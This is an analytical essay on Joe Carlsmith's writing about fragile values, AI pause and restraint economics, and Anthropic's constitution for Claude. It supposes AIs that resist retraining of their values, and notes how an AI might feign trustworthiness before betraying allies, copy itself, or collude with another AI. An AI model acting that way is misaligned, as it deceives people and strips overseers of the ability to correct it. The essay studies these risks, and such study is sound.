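In the fifth essay, "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith argues that this discomfort should grow if we accept Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile". Yudkowsky thinks the future could lose nearly all its value if we got one thing wrong. For example, people who never felt bored might repeat a single perfect experience forever, and people with no wish for contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific changes. But at times Yudkowsky suggests that many small changes to a definition of happiness would do similar damage if a powerful AI acted on the altered definition.

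The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. Suppose that *U* is the right measure of how good a future is, and *V* is slightly wrong. Among familiar options, the ones that do well on *V* also do well on *U*. A powerful AI searches a much larger set of options, where the two may come apart. In the worst case, knowing that an option has the highest possible *V* tells you nothing about its *U*, and you should expect no more from it than from an option picked at random:

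E[*U* | *V* is as high as possible] ≈ E[*U*]

Optimizing hard for slightly wrong values doesn't necessarily lose most of what the right values would achieve. Suppose *U* measures the right values, *V* measures slightly wrong ones, and the two follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9. Of a million options, the one that scores highest on *V* would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on *V* and about 4.4 on *U*. Someone choosing by *V* would still get 90% of what they would have achieved by choosing on *U*. Most of the value would be lost only if the correlation broke down at the extremes, and Carlsmith says that anyone making the argument has to explain when and why it would.

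Human moral theories give some reason to think that it can. Scott Alexander compares them to train lines that share stations for a while and then split up. Under nearly all of the theories, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, he suggests, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would mean singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

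This argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of experience machines. If they still did after a lot of reflection, Yudkowsky would consider them paperclippers. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might be paperclippers to each other. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so they differ in whom they want good things for.

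More reflection might bring people's values together, but nobody has shown that it would, and Yudkowsky's view of ethics gives little reason to expect it. If there are no independent moral truths, no event would reveal that someone's values are bad in the way that a collapsing bridge may reveal that someone's beliefs about bridges are false.

Someone who followed this argument to its conclusion would trust nobody else with the future. She couldn't even trust herself tomorrow, because reading a book or falling in love tonight might slightly change her values. Carlsmith is clear that this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he thinks a great many people would do much better than paperclips. So some part of the argument has to change. Perhaps value is less fragile than it assumes, in which case an AI with roughly decent values might be less of a disaster too. Or perhaps hardly anyone would be safe as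 absolute ruler of the universe, and we shouldn't expect AIs to be either.

Carlsmith favours thinking about the balance of power. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly by preventing anyone from becoming a dictator. But spreading power around isn't sufficient, because a world of rival AIs making staples and thumbtacks might have no people in it, even without a dictator.

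One commenter doubted that adding powerful beings with different values is bad for us. Population growth does this too, and the commenter didn't think a person would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, even with a larger share of the power. This is a good reason not to fear difference in itself. It is less reassuring if the newcomers don't need the people already here, and the commenter made an exception for AIs that are warlike or join forces against humans.

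### Being nicer than a paperclipper

Carlsmith responds to this similarity mainly by arguing that people can differ from paperclippers in how they treat others, as well as in what they want. He calls the norms for treating others well "niceness, liberalism and boundaries". A nice agent gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. Liberalism, in the philosophical sense, lets people with different values live in peace, partly through boundaries around each person's body, home and property.

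Better goals don't make an agent nice. A powerful enough utilitarian who wanted only to maximize pleasure would have a reason to turn everyone's body into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belonged to very slow aliens and wanting to change their society. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter all the aliens as he escaped.

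Carlsmith asks us to imagine a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. A liberal would leave them alone, as he would stamp collectors. Carlsmith then supposes that they are also smarter and more productive than everyone else, and come to own most of the future by honest means. They never hurt anyone, and everyone else keeps a very large backyard, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But it would be very different from killing people and taking their things, and it wouldn't justify the violence we may use against an invader.

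You can defend yourself from a murderer, and compete with others for unclaimed galaxies, without becoming a murderer. This answers much of the charge that people who fear the paperclipper are just like it. But it applies only to people who stick to self-defense and to competing for what is unclaimed. Someone who goes beyond those limits to save the galaxies from paperclips is an aggressor too.

Yudkowsky accepts some limits of this sort. In 2004 he thought that programmers who could use an AI to impose their own values on the future should instead have it do what all of humanity would want in some idealized state, to the extent that people would then agree. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". His reasons included fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks these reasons would also favour including AIs whose interests matter morally, if we already share the world with them.

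In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that we should keep power for now, since we can always hand it over later if that turns out to be right. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI's programmers could give the same reason for keeping power from the rest of humanity.

Niceness might also be a poor defence against an agent that isn't nice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noted in the same discussion that an unscrupulous agent can keep its promises while a good reputation is useful and break them when it can get away with it. Few humans can fake friendship for years before turning on their allies, but an AI might be able to. It could also make allies by copying itself, without winning anyone over. Shulman suggested that two AIs could protect a deal by openly building a third to carry it out and gradually handing over their resources to it.

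Carlsmith says liberalism needs hard power against those who attack it, and he doesn't ask nice people to be defenceless. But liberalism's practical benefits are clearest among agents of roughly equal strength, and Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so strong that people have almost nothing to offer them. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial earlier stages when neither side is that far ahead and both have something to gain from fair treatment.

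Carlsmith also admits that good behaviour isn't enough to preserve love, joy or even consciousness. The beings who have them could lose out in fair competition and disappear, even if every property right survived and every law passed by a democratic vote. Rules against theft and murder don't make anyone care about joy, so it will last only if agents who do care about it have enough power to keep it going.

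## How much control over AI is justified

People who care about joy may need some power to protect it, but that doesn't settle how much power anyone should have over AI. In "When 'yang' goes wrong", Carlsmith puts off the question of which risks of Stalin-like tyranny are worth taking to prevent which threats. In a footnote, he complains that people tend to argue about top-down and bottom-up control from mood and general leanings, when the answer depends on the details. He would extend the ban on basement bioweapons to AI if the same logic applies, but that ban covers one dangerous activity, and enforcing it might take a police force rather than a "Gardener" who controls everything.

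In "Loving a world you don't trust", Carlsmith holds that the right response to an enemy is sometimes to defeat it, or to kill it if nothing better will work, and that we often have to decide before we fully understand what we are fighting. He resists the idea that we should find something sacred in whatever is dark. Smallpox, for example, was simply bad. While working on the series, he once lost his taste for something he had been writing about yin, because people already seemed to him weak and vulnerable enough. But he also praises growth and technology in the same essay. Yang can mean building the AI that cures cancer as well as stopping a dangerous one.

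### The price of waiting

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) weighs these two aims against each other. Carlsmith published it in March, four months after joining Anthropic. He says he speaks only for himself, but Anthropic builds AI and would have to obey the rules he discusses.

Carlsmith discusses capability restraint, which means steering, slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that everyone may die if developers don't have that time. He says that people who accept this risk but still reject restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die". He wants the world at least to develop the ability to slow or stop AI development, so that it can do so if the evidence becomes more worrying.

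Delaying superintelligence also carries risks, which Carlsmith estimates. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether you care more about humanity's future or about people alive now. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that yearly reduction for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

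Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who would hold AI back over a risk of 1% or less, or until somebody formally proves it safe. In a 2026 analysis that considers only people alive today, Bostrom favours a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith would often wait longer because he gives a lot of weight to future generations.

### Stopping companies and stopping countries

Within one country, a regulator can halt a project without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies planes but doesn't build them. An AI company could likewise send a neutral regulator a safety case (a detailed argument that its next system won't cause a catastrophe) and wait for approval. Its competitors would stay in business and keep their secrets. The regulator would gain some power, but it wouldn't control any powerful AI itself, and governments already have this sort of power over medicines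 and nuclear plants.

Rival states have no neutral party to turn to. If the United States sent its safety case to an international body, it would assume that some staff might be working for China and that its best algorithms would leak. Each country would also suspect the other of running a secret project, which leaked algorithms would speed up. They could avoid this by sharing everything, but then the country that was ahead would give up its lead. They could also merge their efforts into a single project, or one could become strong enough to impose its rules on the other, but in either case whoever approves the AI would also control it.

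Enforcement adds to the danger. Computing power is fairly easy to monitor, because advanced chips depend on a handful of companies and large data centres are hard to hide. If a country throws out the inspectors, others could threaten to attack its data centres, and Carlsmith even considers building approved ones where they would be easy to hit. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. He compares it to biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in a huge programme for years despite having signed a treaty against them. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden AI research, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

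The alternative to watching everyone is having enough power to overpower them. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperate. Such a coalition could also enforce limits on AI, which would resemble Yudkowsky's pivotal act, but performed by governments. Carlsmith works for Amodei, but one of his central concerns is restraint through military dominance, "even a democratic one".

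Carlsmith doesn't conclude that restraint threatens freedom more than unrestrained development, which could also leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else. A slower pace would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances. Governments that don't believe in the risk of misaligned AI might join an agreement to restrain development just to keep a rival from gaining military supremacy. The agreement could divide oversight among independent bodies, require them to be open about their decisions, and set dates when their powers expire.

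These safeguards are weakest in the worst case, when the body they are meant to limit has overwhelming military force. A sunset clause works only if somebody can make the body give up its powers, and nobody could do that in this case. Carlsmith also notes that technical research rarely goes backwards during a pause, but the concentration of power can easily get worse. He thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint might help authoritarian countries catch up.

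### Whether to hold back if your rival does

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if a rival country does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between those the two countries would have created.

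If your rival is racing, you have good reason to race too, since winning makes extinction less likely and gives you the order you prefer. But suppose your rival holds back. Carlsmith doesn't work out how much you would have to like the shared order in order to hold back as well, but the sum is simple. Count extinction as 0 and your own order as 1, and call the value of the shared order *s*. Racing is worth 0.5 × 1, and holding back is worth 0.9 × *s*. You should hold back if

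*s* > 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

Holding back is the better choice whenever the shared order is worth more than about 56% as much as your own. It can then be stable for both sides to race or for both to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they expect the others to leave. Assuming that a rival will race can therefore lead both sides to race.

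Whether to race or hold back depends heavily on how much you distrust your rival's values. If the shared order is exactly halfway between yours and theirs, holding back is better as long as their order is worth more than a ninth of yours. If you think a future under your rival is as bad as extinction, racing is better, but only by an expected value of 50 to 45. A deep atheist who sees other people as little better than paperclippers therefore has a reason to race that a more trusting person lacks.

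The result also depends on the 10% figure. If going slowly only reduced the risk to 30%, the shared order would have to be worth 71% as much as your own. Carlsmith also warns that real leaders may not believe in the danger at all, and might then race whatever anyone else did.

### How long a pause could last

Even if both countries keep their word, someone else may not. A paused leader's advantage shrinks because better algorithms let others do the same work with less computing power. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold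 a year, which would cut the time to about 15 months.

| Rogue's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Time to catch up if needs halve every 8 months | Time to catch up at a sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 31 months |

These figures assume that the rogue starts with the best algorithms and that progress continues at the same rate. A pause would probably slow progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building a potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, especially if it tightened the limits on computing power as algorithms improved.

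The faster rate makes a delay of a few years harder to achieve. Each tenfold cut in the chips rogues can get adds only 15 months, and finding the last hidden chips will probably require the most intrusive searches. Stopping well before AI becomes dangerous would help more, since a rogue that caught up with the leader would still be some way from dangerous AI.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a much longer delay under what it calls Plan A. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which the two countries would regulate frontier AI together so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners. Daniel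 Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim was roughly a decade of slower, transparent development.

Carlsmith wrote his essay before Plan A came out, so the comparison isn't his. He is not confident that a pause could last ten years. If the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 over a decade. But Plan A would slow development without freezing it, so a rogue actor would have to catch up with a leader that was still advancing. Openness between the two countries would also make it easier for them to check each other's work, but the leader would have to reveal its secrets, which Carlsmith expects national security officials to resist.

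Plan A, a proposed agreement between two governments, wouldn't create a single ruler, because each government could monitor the other. That might not reassure countries that had no say in the deal. Scott Alexander, who in 2014 wanted a Gardener over the entire universe, welcomed the plan on his blog, though it falls well short of a Gardener. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan "a wish list".

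### Lewis and the conditioners

People who have permission to build an AI still have to decide what it should value. C. S. Lewis argues in *The Abolition of Man* that shaping minds in this way is tyranny, and Carlsmith examines his argument in the seventh essay of the series, "On the abolition of man".

Lewis imagines a generation that learns to decide the values of everyone who comes after it. In practice a few people, whom he calls the conditioners, would decide. Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao. A teacher who believes in the Tao passes on values that the teacher must also obey, like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. The conditioners see morality as something else to manufacture. They treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chicks, raising them for purposes the chicks know nothing about. Lewis concluded that all rule is tyranny without a belief in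 objective values.

AI developers look rather like Lewis's conditioners. They try to engineer what their systems want, and many of them, Carlsmith included, doubt that objective moral truths exist. But Carlsmith points out that even if Lewis were right about what follows from this doubt, that wouldn't show the doubt is mistaken. Lewis's argument would also condemn ordinary parents. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that dying for his country is sweet and seemly. If there are no objective values, any lesson the father chooses comes from his own preferences, and a small child has no settled values for him to consult.

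Carlsmith's next reply distinguishes creating someone from changing someone who already exists, as in his boulder example. Suppose you create Bob, who loves joy, and give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Lewis would say that you had made the choice for him. Carlsmith says that Bob chooses freely, because he acts on his own reasons and nobody is threatening him. Likewise, if you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would want what you now want, you would be no less free to quit your job.

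This shows that deciding what a new person will value doesn't have to be slavery. It can still be tyranny, though. Carlsmith's example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

Carlsmith also denies that people who reject objective morality have to treat others as animals to be managed. They can still care about whether someone agreed to be influenced, understood what was happening and was free to leave. He is willing to let others try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but very unwilling to let them edit his brain. Believing in objective morality doesn't settle which ways of influencing people are acceptable, since a Christian can think that Christianity is true and still oppose the Inquisition.

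These replies are weakest for AI training, which Carlsmith admits isn't much like diverting a boulder. Developers repeatedly adjust a network's internal connections until it behaves as they want. If the system comes to have values of its own and doesn't want them changed, further training starts to look like brainwashing, at least if the system can be wronged.

Forcibly changing a mind's values might be justified in self-defence. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to kill five children, whom you can stop only with a dart that permanently makes him kind. He thinks you may fire it because of the murders, not because the Nazi's values differ from yours. You wouldn't be justified in using it on a law-abiding neighbour who stacks paperclips in her backyard. By the same reasoning, it is easier to justify training an AI not to attack people than training an already safe AI to be an ideal servant when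 it wants to stay as it is.

Making AIs safe may also require less control over their values than the fear of paperclippers suggests. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, from November 2025, Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe even if we wouldn't trust it as a dictator. The argument that value is fragile is about a mind with absolute power, so it doesn't apply to an AI that reliably stays within limits. Developers could be less exact about what such an AI likes, but they would have to be sure it would keep respecting those limits in new situations, including one where it could take over.

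### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Carlsmith has since helped make such choices for a real system. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues give the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of ethics in general. Their reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values without anyone, including Claude, knowing. They want Claude to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right.

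Tyrants have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, so an AI that accepted every order would be very useful to a tyrant. Askell and colleagues say that oversight doesn't mean "blind obedience, including towards Anthropic", and that Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector. They want it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. However, Claude shouldn't sabotage the people who are entitled to stop or correct it.

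This limits Anthropic only partly, because the company wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. A company that wanted an obedient AI could train a separate one, which is a good reason for outsiders to be able to check what it trains.

Some critics object to the people who wrote Anthropic's constitution. In *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*, a Washington Free Beacon article, Sibarium (2026) reported that several senior Anthropic employees don't believe in objective morality, and found this awkward in a company that trains its AI to be good. He quoted a 2020 post in which Carlsmith conceded that an AI that maximized paperclips at the cost of human life would do nothing wrong "in the eyes of the universe".

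This is close to Lewis's complaint, and Carlsmith's replies to Lewis apply to it. He doesn't think murder is wrong independently of anyone's attitudes, but he opposes it himself and has spent years trying to prevent that outcome. He is also less sure of his anti-realism than Sibarium's examples suggest. In the essay on Lewis, he calls it his best guess and says he wants people to be able to notice if it is wrong. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine 2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, says developers should teach models to be good the way we teach people, and parents rarely settle the foundations of ethics first.

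Anthropic hopes that Claude won't need to settle them either. Zvi quotes that hope in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* but is less comfortable with it, because AI will keep creating new situations where ordinary moral intuitions are a poor guide.

Sibarium's criticism has more force as a question about authority. A company could at least claim to be teaching moral truths if they exist, but otherwise it needs another reason why its employees should choose the values of a system that so many people use, and their thoughtfulness isn't enough. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Carlsmith suggested that official democratic processes might one day have a say in documents like Claude's constitution. Anthropic consulted outside reviewers and several Claude models on the current version, but made the decisions itself.
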